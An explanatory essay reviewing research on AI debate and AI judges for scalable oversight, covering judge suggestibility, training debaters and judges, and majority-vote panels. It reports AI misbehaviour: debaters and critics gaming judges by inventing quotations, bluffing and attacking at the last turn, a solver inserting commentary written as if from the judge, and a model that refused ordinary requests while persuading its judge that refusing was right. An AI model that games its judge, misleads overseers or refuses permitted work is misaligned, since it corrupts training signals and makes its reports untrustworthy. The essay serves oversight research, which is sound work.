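Elasky and colleagues noticed that the larger Qwen judge sometimes overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly said that a program worked. In one case, the judge wrote that the program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line just above prevented this. It then wrote two contradictory traces of the same example. Requiring the judge to give a counterexample seemed to have encouraged it to make one up.

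Removing the stern instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. About half of debate's apparent advantage on this pairing therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse when it heard only one side.

The researchers explain this by saying that the stern instructions made the judge overrule correct proposers, but that can account for only part of the change. False rejections were only 3.5% of the judge's consultancy verdicts, and removing them all would have raised macro-F1 to about 0.73. The judge must also have caught more wrong programs with the simpler instructions, perhaps because it no longer needed a failing input to call a program wrong. If so, the stern instructions, which were meant to make the judge careful, had also led it to accept more wrong programs.

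The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because the judge began to return malformed verdicts. Instructions that improve one judge can evidently make another worse, so developers would have to test them on each model they use.

Replacing the judge with one as large as the debaters worked better than changing its instructions. With the original instructions, this raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 when judging from the solution alone, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate. A critic and a better judge are largely substitutes, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where no better judge exists.

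### Rebuttals added little

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the benefit. For the three successful pairings in the first set of experiments, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later arguments on 94% to 99% of problems. The smallest judge was easier to sway. Rebuttals moved it from rejecting a solution to accepting it 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times, but its error rate barely changed.

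Rebuttals also take time and money. Elasky and colleagues estimate that a full debate between the Opus models costs $1.55 per puzzle, and the short version $0.76. They suggest having an independent critic check a solution once, then giving the judge both the solution and the critique. Their suggestion fits Khan and colleagues' finding that longer debates didn't help AI judges.

But these models weren't being trained on the verdicts. With training, a proposer may learn to write a more honest defence if a critic can answer it, and an experiment without training can't show that benefit. The critic's opening was also sincere. If critics learned to invent convincing faults, the proposer's reply might be the judge's only protection. Some critics invented faults even without such training. On code, they objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, often after tracing it wrongly.

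### Is it debate, and is the score fair?

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected that the set-up isn't adversarial, because the critic is free to agree. The commenter thought such a critic was like a grader with some helpful scaffolding, while oversight researchers need to know what happens when the systems try to beat each other.

The researchers accept the description. They chose this design because forcing a critic to attack a correct solution would put the critic's side at a disadvantage in the comparison with open consultancy. They plan to train models on both kinds of game. In their cooperative version, a proposer and critic who disagree compete for the reward, while two who agree get nothing, or a penalty if they are both wrong. That penalty would discourage lazy agreement only if someone noticed that both were wrong, which these judges were poor at doing.

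I think the objection limits what the results can show. They are good evidence of how a judge uses a sincere second opinion, but much weaker evidence of how it responds to a critic who benefits from misleading it.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Judges agree with a lone consultant more than they should, and macro-F1 rewards a judge for spreading its verdicts more evenly, even if they are random. If a share $p$ of solutions is right and a judge accepts a random share $q$, its expected score is roughly

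$$\frac12\left(\frac{2pq}{p+q} + \frac{2(1-p)(1-q)}{2-p-q}\right).$$

For the larger Qwen pair on code, 73.7% of solutions were right. The judge accepted 79.0% of all solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges accepting solutions at random at these rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the actual difference was 14 points. The researchers also recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, which is zero for any random judge. Debate still did significantly better in all five cases where they had claimed a gain.

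This rebuts the claim that the gains are an illusion, but their size depends on the measure. On mathematics, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 by about 15 points but its accuracy by only 2.5. On puzzles, accuracy rose by about 11 points for both pairs, a large gain.

### Judges that can look for themselves

Some of these judges failed because they tried to work out what a program would do without running it, and made mistakes. A judge that can run the program doesn't have this problem. Developers increasingly use such judges to grade AI agents. The judges get a record of what the agent did, along with tools to run code, query databases and open files.

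*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence gathered in this way protects a judge from suggestion. Four AI judges assessed about 980 pieces of agents' work, from database changes to web research, for which the researchers knew the right verdict. Each judge assessed every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the test with a note added to the judges' instructions claiming, without evidence, that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

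| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if the note appears only when it is wrong | Accuracy if it always contradicts the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway. Sonnet's accuracy fell little because the note swayed it less often and corrected about as many mistakes as it caused.

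A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only glancing at the work, still overturned 8% of correct verdicts. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since two rounds of judging without a note would also sometimes differ.

### Effort without effect

The two Claude judges changed a correct verdict more often in cases where they had taken more steps, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. That doesn't fit the explanation that they simply read the note and stopped work, in which case the remedy would be to make them investigate. The two open-weight judges changed a correct verdict less often when they had taken more steps, with correlations of −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS.

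Extra investigation clearly didn't protect the Claude judges from suggestion, but these correlations don't show that it made them more suggestible. Nobody controlled how long they worked, and harder cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt. A judge that finds evidence against the note may also keep looking for a way to reconcile the two.

Brown and colleagues had three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classify the harmful changes by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In 75% of cases for Opus and 67% for Sonnet, the judge had investigated properly and reached the correct conclusion, then overruled itself. In one case, the judge had to decide whether an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. It counted the records and found all 200, but failed the agent because the expert had supposedly found otherwise.

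The open-weight judges failed in more varied ways. Some invented a reason for changing the verdict, such as a requirement the task had never included. Others stopped checking too soon. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's staff records but had made up a table of 12 employees. Without the note, a judge made 30 queries, found records for about 300,000 real employees and gave the work 25 out of 100. With the note saying the work was complete, it made 11 queries, never looked at the real records and gave 95.

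The judge that counted 200 records and then ignored the count was effectively idle, because its verdict didn't depend on its checking. It was also biased towards whatever the note claimed. More effort would not have fixed either problem.

Deferring to the expert may have been reasonable, since the judge had no way of knowing that the expert was fictional. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time, a real expert is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right in 86% of cases, so a judge who only wants to be correct should usually defer. But an overseer who already has the expert's verdict learns nothing from a judge who repeats it. The calculation also relies on the judge's average accuracy, and a direct count of the records is much stronger evidence than that average suggests.

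### Which suggestions work, and what reduces them

Brown and colleagues varied the note in a different task, where Sonnet marked which types of error a failed agent had made from a list of seven or nine. Sonnet marked about 65% of the error types it would otherwise have left blank when told in the note that they were present, compared with 22% when asked to check for them. In further tests, confident wording had nearly three times the effect of tentative wording, and a claim from a human expert had twice the effect of one from an earlier AI judge.

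An overseer who wants to pass on a concern should therefore present it as something to check. The results also matter for debate, where a dishonest debater could claim that experts have already confirmed its answer. The strongest note led Sonnet to mark 77% of the blank categories when the note was in the instructions and 43% when it was in the record of the agent's work. A debater's claims would appear in a transcript, which is more like the record, so they would probably influence the judge less than an instruction would, but still have some effect.

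On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to push into condemning good work than into approving bad work. In the debate experiments, however, most errors were false acceptances. AI judges therefore seem to be lenient or harsh depending on what they have just read, rather than having a fixed tendency either way.

The best of four remedies was a single line warning Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable. It reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of mistakes that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each point barely helped, which makes sense if the judge already has the evidence but weighs it wrongly.

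Brown and colleagues stress the corrections lost to the warning and argue that judges should learn when to trust an earlier verdict. Until judges can do that, the warning looks worthwhile. If Sonnet starts out right on 75 of 100 cases, a note that always contradicts its verdict would spoil about 13 correct verdicts and fix 7 or 8 wrong ones. With the warning, the note would spoil about 4 and fix 3. These numbers would change if earlier reviews were usually right, and the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect.

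### Do judges favour their own kind?

A model may favour an answer because of its position or length, or because the model wrote it. Zheng and others identified this last tendency in a 2023 study of chatbot judges, cited by Elasky and colleagues. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 work, cited by Brown and colleagues, that models can recognise their own outputs and prefer them.

The experiment with tool-using judges offers a hint of the same thing. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the agents' work in two of the five sets of tasks, one of software repairs and one of jobs done in a computer terminal. Brown and colleagues point out that the Sonnet judge changed its correct verdicts less often than the Opus judge on these two sets, which would fit a preference for its own work. But Sonnet also changed its verdicts less often than Opus on the other three sets, so this evidence is weak.

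Sonnet's wrong verdicts are more suggestive. When it judged other agents' work, a contrary note led it to correct between 60% and 75% of its wrong verdicts. When it judged its own work, it corrected only 7% of them on the software repairs and none of 37 on the terminal tasks. Every other judge corrected a larger share on the same two sets. Sonnet seems to have been unusually unlikely to correct verdicts on its own work, although how it handles those kinds of task could also be a factor. Having all four judges assess several agents' attempts at the same tasks would separate the two explanations.

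A judge may also share a similar model's mistakes, even if it doesn't prefer that model's work. When two copies of one model debate, a judge's preference for that model's style favors neither side, but an error that the judge and both debaters make will go unnoticed. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, every judge came from the same model family as the debaters. A reader of their post suggested that this might help the judge follow the arguments, or might make it miss the same flaws the debaters miss. The researchers thought the second more likely and planned to test judges from other families.

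Brown and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a rough comparison between judges from Sonnet's own model family and judges from others. On the terminal tasks, which Sonnet had done, the two Claude judges were right 63% and 67% of the time without any note, compared with 76% for Qwen and 83% for GPT-OSS. Qwen and GPT-OSS weren't better judges in general, since both Claude models beat them on the database, file and web-research tasks. But they had no advantage on Sonnet's software repairs, where both Claude judges scored 79%, Qwen 78% and GPT-OSS 71%. The terminal set has only about 112 items, and the researchers didn't design the experiment to compare model families.

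An overseer who chooses a judge from another model family may also have to accept a weaker one. On the database tasks, GPT-OSS was right 55% of the time and Opus 74%, so choosing GPT-OSS for its independence would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

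## What does training do to judges and to the debaters they reward?

The models that argued in those experiments gained nothing when the judge made a mistake. In training they would, because the judge's verdict decides which arguments they learn to make, so any mistake the judge makes reliably becomes a way to win. Developers can also train the judge, usually by rewarding it for correct verdicts on questions with known answers. This is meant to reduce the judge's errors, but training debaters on its verdicts still encourages them to find the ones that remain.

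### How debaters find a judge's weaknesses

In a typical training run, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. A program then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new questions, often for hundreds of steps. If a writing habit raises scores whether or not the answer is right, answers with that habit will be common among the high-scoring ones, and the model will pick it up even without any information about the judge.

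In an invented example, a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but 95% of answers that contain a certain phrase, whether right or wrong. At first, 60% of answers are right and 1% contain the phrase. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Answers with the phrase | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
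|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 64% | 60% |
| 7 | 5% | 81% | 97% |
| 24 | 51% | 88% | 80% |
| 40 | 94% | 94% | 62% |

Accuracy rises at first because the model quickly stops giving ordinary wrong answers. It then falls because the judge rewards the phrase more than being right. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would think the model was improving throughout. If the judge's mistakes were random, there would be no phrase to learn, and accuracy would keep rising towards 100%.

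A model trained against a judge can learn to earn its reward without doing what the reward was for. Researchers call this judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. Debate is supposed to limit it by giving an opponent a reason to expose it, but the opponent is training against the same judge and can learn to hack the judge too.

### Early evidence from reading questions

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had found no significant improvement. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and they argued for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments.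 Both models are now several generations old.

At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each one and trained the debater towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. They never told the debaters which answers were true. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version that had only imitated earlier transcripts won 31%. The judge became four percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge got no better at telling when they were right.

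After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the second change was barely significant. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters that had done best with the first judge also did best with the second (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the first judge's quirks.

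Refutation seems to have contributed little. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant. Averaging their verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Accuracy was 75% when judges saw both consultants together and 77% with debate. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and judges were just as accurate in single-round debates, where the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as in longer ones. The experiment couldn't show whether debate makes a model's answers more truthful, because the researchers assigned each model its answer.

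### Training a solver and its critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let training change the answers too. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played two roles. As Alice, it solved a competition mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that stayed fixed throughout training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

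The researchers compared this with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with a version in which an answer checker rewarded Alice for being right.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers, a modest gain of two percentage points. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, while in the baseline it peaked and then fell as the judge's approval kept rising, much as in the invented example. Developers who don't have the answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

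The baseline judge also became less thorough during training, though nobody had changed the judge itself. Alice learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge or Bob. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included such commentary. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, the judge kept working through the solution step by step. So whether a judge checks a solution can depend on what the debaters have learned to write as well as on the judge.

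The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. At any given step, the debate version of Alice had received much less training. This could explain part of the delay before any hacking appeared, but it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate how certain that difference is, because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

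Two other remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The judge's weaknesses may also be easier to learn than mathematics. Alice scored much better on training problems than on new ones when the reward came from known answers, but the gap was smaller when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge can be used on most questions, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil training on the rest.

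### The critic learns to hack too

In preliminary runs, the judge was biased towards length, and Bob wrote longer and longer critiques until he won on almost every problem. The researchers then penalised critiques over a set limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. The limits worked, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers now think that judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

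Even with a limit, Bob wasn't honest. In most runs his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because conceding earned him nothing. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she eventually solved the problems instead, because that won more votes.

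In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty doesn't matter much. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob is like a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client regardless of guilt. But Alice and Bob were the same model, so the model that developers would release has also been rewarded for misleading a judge. The experiment didn't test whether it became more deceptive in other settings.

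Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster when she argued alone. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought accuracy almost back to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Both players also became more aggressive, but the benefit of an extra round seems to depend on how much the judge can do alone.

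Another test suggests that the judge, rather than the critic, may limit what debate can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, on problems with known answers. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too erratically, for Bob to learn from its votes. In either case, a critic can recognize the right answer and still fail to convince the judge.

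### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, which shows more severe hacking by the critic. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate during training, and its final accuracy was between that of a version rewarded by the judge alone and one rewarded from known answers. But in the longer form of debate, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it started rejecting correct solutions.

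The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer couldn't reply. A judge as large as the debaters showed the same trend, but more gradually.

The proposer could keep improving despite the judge's wrong verdicts because training depends on how answers score relative to each other. Suppose a judge has been pressured into rejecting most answers, and accepts only 10% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer still earns twice as much on average as a wrong one, but the training signal is much weaker. If a model makes eight attempts at a question and four are right, this judge will reject all eight 53% of the time, and the model will then learn nothing from that question.

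Each protocol was run only once, so the ranking of the protocols is tentative. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and that limiting each response to 768 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) made the problems harder. The finding of hacking is more reliable than the ranking, because the cause of the hacking is visible in the transcripts. The critic was rewarded only for rejections and always spoke last. A penalty for false criticism, or simultaneous final statements, might help, but the critic could then find another weakness to exploit.

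### Does the critic have to be trained?

If the critic causes so much trouble, developers might prefer to leave it untrained. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this idea in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. Instead of training the debaters, they simulated training by picking the solutions that a weaker judge liked best.

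On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when the judge saw no critiques. Showing the judge ordinary critiques removed this effect. Picking the critiques that most damaged the proposer added almost nothing, which suggests that an ordinary critic provides most of the benefit.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because one method puts more pressure on the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 finished solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses now and then, whereas hundreds of training steps can make a very rare trick more common and give the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread from one question to another. The result from actual training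 seems the better guide to long training runs, though neither group has settled the matter.

Rewards that work in theory don't guarantee that training will succeed either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol for arguments whose flaws neither side can find. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they report that the debates still failed.

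### Training a judge on known answers

An AI judge can learn from examples in two main ways. It can imitate correct verdicts, sometimes with the reasoning behind them, or it can write its own reasoning and verdict and receive a reward if the verdict matches the known answer. The second method doesn't prescribe how to check, so the judge can discover what works.

Training can reduce deference. Before training, Arnesen and colleagues' judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time. Training on human verdicts made the judge more accurate and better calibrated. Training can also teach judges to do more work. In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on synthetic examples to train a 32-billion-parameter judge that wrote its own criteria, worked out a reference answer and revised its first assessments. It beat the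 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

A judge also learns how common right answers are in its training examples. If half the examples are right, a well-calibrated judge might give a flawed answer a 30% chance of being right. If it later judges a system that is right 95% of the time, it should raise that chance to 89% on the same evidence. A judge that still says 30% will reject many good answers, even though it has no leaning of its own.

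### Do the gains carry over?

Nobody can directly count a judge's mistakes on questions without known answers, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used the smaller models to reward other models for answering general requests.

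In the reinforcement-learning stage, a small judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the strong judge's score was $s$ received

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}.$$

Like the Brier payment, this rewards accuracy without favouring a side. The table shows how closely each judge matched the strong judge on a test set (100 is a perfect match) and what happened when each judge was used to train another model.

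| Small judge | Agreement with the strong judge | Strong judge's view of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained only by reward | 85.1 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the strong judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
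| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the strong judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The test scores are a poor guide to which judge can safely give rewards. The larger judge without reasoning agreed with the strong judge more often than did the smallest judge that had copied the strong judge's reasoning, but models trained with the larger judge learned to exploit it. Judges taught to reason in about 43 tokens also produced more reward hacking than those that used about 980.

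The results in the last two rows look better than the answers were. Liu and colleagues examined more than 100 answers from the model trained by the smallest of these judges. The model consistently refused ordinary requests and added text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. The strong judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers added instructions to watch for the trick. On a public creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

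A small judge that learns to reason like a strong one probably also learns some of the strong judge's blind spots. Debaters trained against the small judge then learn tricks that work on both. A person paid to predict an expert's judgments has a similar problem.

This affects how researchers can test debate on questions without clear answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest keeping a more powerful judge out of training and using its verdicts to measure progress. That is better than trusting the judge that gave the rewards, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment the more powerful judge's verdicts would have indicated excellent progress. People would also need to read a sample of the answers. Reading a sample was enough to expose a model that refused everything, but it may not expose a subtle mistake in a long argument.

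Training judges on questions with known answers improves them on similar questions, but there is little evidence yet that it makes them safe to use for training models on questions without known answers. The risk is greatest when a model trains on its own verdicts without reference answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that this makes the model's answers more persuasive but not more accurate.

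### Should the judge stay fixed?

Kenton et al. and Arnesen et al. kept their judges fixed while the debaters trained. A fixed judge makes it easier to compare debaters from different stages of training, and its verdicts can't drift unnoticed. But its mistakes also stay the same, which gives the debaters time to find them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it.

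A fixed judge can also lose its calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a judge's calibration has to hold as the model trains. Suppose 60 of every 100 answers are right, and 48 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones look thorough. A judge that gives each thorough-looking answer an 80% chance of being right is then calibrated on those answers. If the model learns to make every answer look thorough but still gets only 60% of them right, the judge will still give each one an 80% chance.

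Retraining the judge can correct this if someone supplies accurate new labels. In the invented example with the phrase, accuracy fell to 80% after 24 rounds. If developers then check some answers and teach the judge to ignore the phrase, accuracy returns to 99% within five more rounds. The model may find another weakness, so developers would have to keep checking new answers.

Suppose instead that the new labels come from the judge's own verdicts. It has accepted 95% of the answers with the phrase, so retraining teaches it to treat the phrase as a sign of quality. The judge then comes to favour whatever the debaters have learned to write. It would agree very closely with its labels even though its verdicts were at their least useful.

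Debate with a trained critic is a compromise between keeping the judge fixed and retraining it. The judge stays fixed, but the critic keeps adapting to the proposer and can point out new tricks as they appear. Kenton and colleagues expect this to work better than retraining the judge as models grow more capable, because the critic improves along with the proposer. But the fixed judge still has to decide between them, and the critic can exploit the judge's flaws too.

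The judge may also change between generations of models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next. A model that learned to exploit its own judge might accept the same tricks when it judges its successor. None of these experiments followed more than one generation, so they can't rule this out.

### Can people learn to judge?

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias need experiments with people. They wanted to know who judges well and whether others can learn to do it.

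Later experiments have mostly tested judge selection. Khan and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers both screened their judges, but neither compared trained judges with similar untrained people. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved as it went on, so practice may help, but they were reviewing code, not judging debates.

A proper test would randomly assign some people to practise on debates with known answers, telling them after each verdict whether they were right, and then give everyone new debates. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy, researchers would need about 900 verdicts from each group, or more if each person judged many debates.

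Researchers would also have to check what the judges had learned. A course on the tricks of dishonest critics might make judges more suspicious of all critics. The judges would then reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones, without being better at telling the two apart. Testing the judges against debaters that had trained on other judges would show whether they had learned something more general than how to spot a few familiar tricks.

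Developers can keep an AI judge unchanged between debates, but a human judge may come to trust the debaters more after they give a long run of correct answers. If developers train an AI judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, the AI may also copy the human judges' mistakes.

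## Do several judges do better than one?

Training won't remove every mistake a judge makes, so an overseer might put each debate to several judges and follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. If each judge is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent of each other, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

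The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78.4% of the time and a panel of five is right 83.7% of the time. Theorems like this one are central to arguments that democracies tend to make correct decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

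The effect reverses if judges are wrong more often than they are right. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) compares the theorem to a knife's edge, because with judges even slightly below 50%, a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong. Judges who are right 41.3% of the time fall to 37.1% as a panel of three. (People in one experiment described below started at exactly that level.)

In a panel of judges, independence matters as much as accuracy. If three judges are each right 70% of the time but make all their mistakes on the same questions, the panel is also right 70% of the time.

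### One vote among several

A judge in a panel of three decides the case only when the other two disagree. If each judge is independently right 70% of the time, the other two disagree in 42% of cases. In a panel of five, the other four have to split evenly, which happens in 26% of cases. So as the panel grows, a judge who cares about its verdict has less reason to work hard.

In the small model of the judge's choice, a neutral judge who decides alone and starts at even odds will check when a correct verdict is worth more than twice the effort of checking. With two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the verdict has to be worth 4.8 times the effort, and with four such colleagues, 7.6 times. More accurate colleagues weaken the incentive to check even further. Two colleagues who are each right 90% of the time disagree in only 18% of cases, so the verdict has to be worth 11 times the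 effort.

A panel that has stopped checking can easily do worse than one judge who still checks. Suppose a careful judge is right 80% of the time and a judge who only skims the debate is right 60% of the time. Even if the skimming judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three of them and 68% with five. It would take 17 to match the careful judge.

Social loafing is psychologists' term for the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. A company that settles disputes with online juries writes in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* that the effect typically appears in traditional juries. This is weak evidence because the company is defending its own product, but the incentive to work less hard in a group is clear enough without it.

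An employer can restore the incentive to check by paying each judge for the accuracy of their own verdict instead of the panel's. A judge's gain from checking then doesn't depend on the size of the panel. However, the employer has to pay every judge and still needs some known answers to score verdicts against, because paying judges for agreeing with each other can reward them for all taking the same shortcut.

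### AI judges that make the same mistakes

A developer can run any number of copies of an AI judge, and each copy works just as hard when others are voting. But their mistakes are far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight AI judges from two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. In one test, they had each judge pick the better answer in 419 pairs designed to mislead it, then ran the same model several times and took a majority vote.

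The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel of five would have been right only about 43% of the time. The slight rise amounts to eight pairs of answers and may be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the copies' errors were correlated. A correlation $\rho$ of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the copies always fail together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax.

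To predict a panel's accuracy, the researchers gave each question its own difficulty. On a given question, each copy is right with probability $q$, where

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

The average of $q$ over all questions is $p$, the accuracy of a single judge. When $\rho$ is high, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, so nearly all the copies are right or nearly all are wrong. This model's predictions typically missed by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence missed by eight or nine. For judges who are right 70% of the time, it gives:

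| Correlation of errors | One judge | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes about half of the benefit of a panel of five.

Yang and colleagues found that mixing model families, an apparently obvious way to reduce the correlation, still left panels doing worse than independent judges would have. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small language models. The researchers tested all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%.

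*SLMJury* gives a formula for why the gains stop. If $K$ judges each make errors at rate $\epsilon$ with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the judges are independent, so a panel of $K$ correlated judges is worth $K/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, five judges are worth about 1.3 independent judges, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 1.4.

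AI judges can also agree with each other but disagree with the people whose view matters. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked authors to rank feedback on their papers. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked that report last. The authors may have been wrong about which feedback was most useful, but a unanimous vote by the AI judges would have been no evidence either way.

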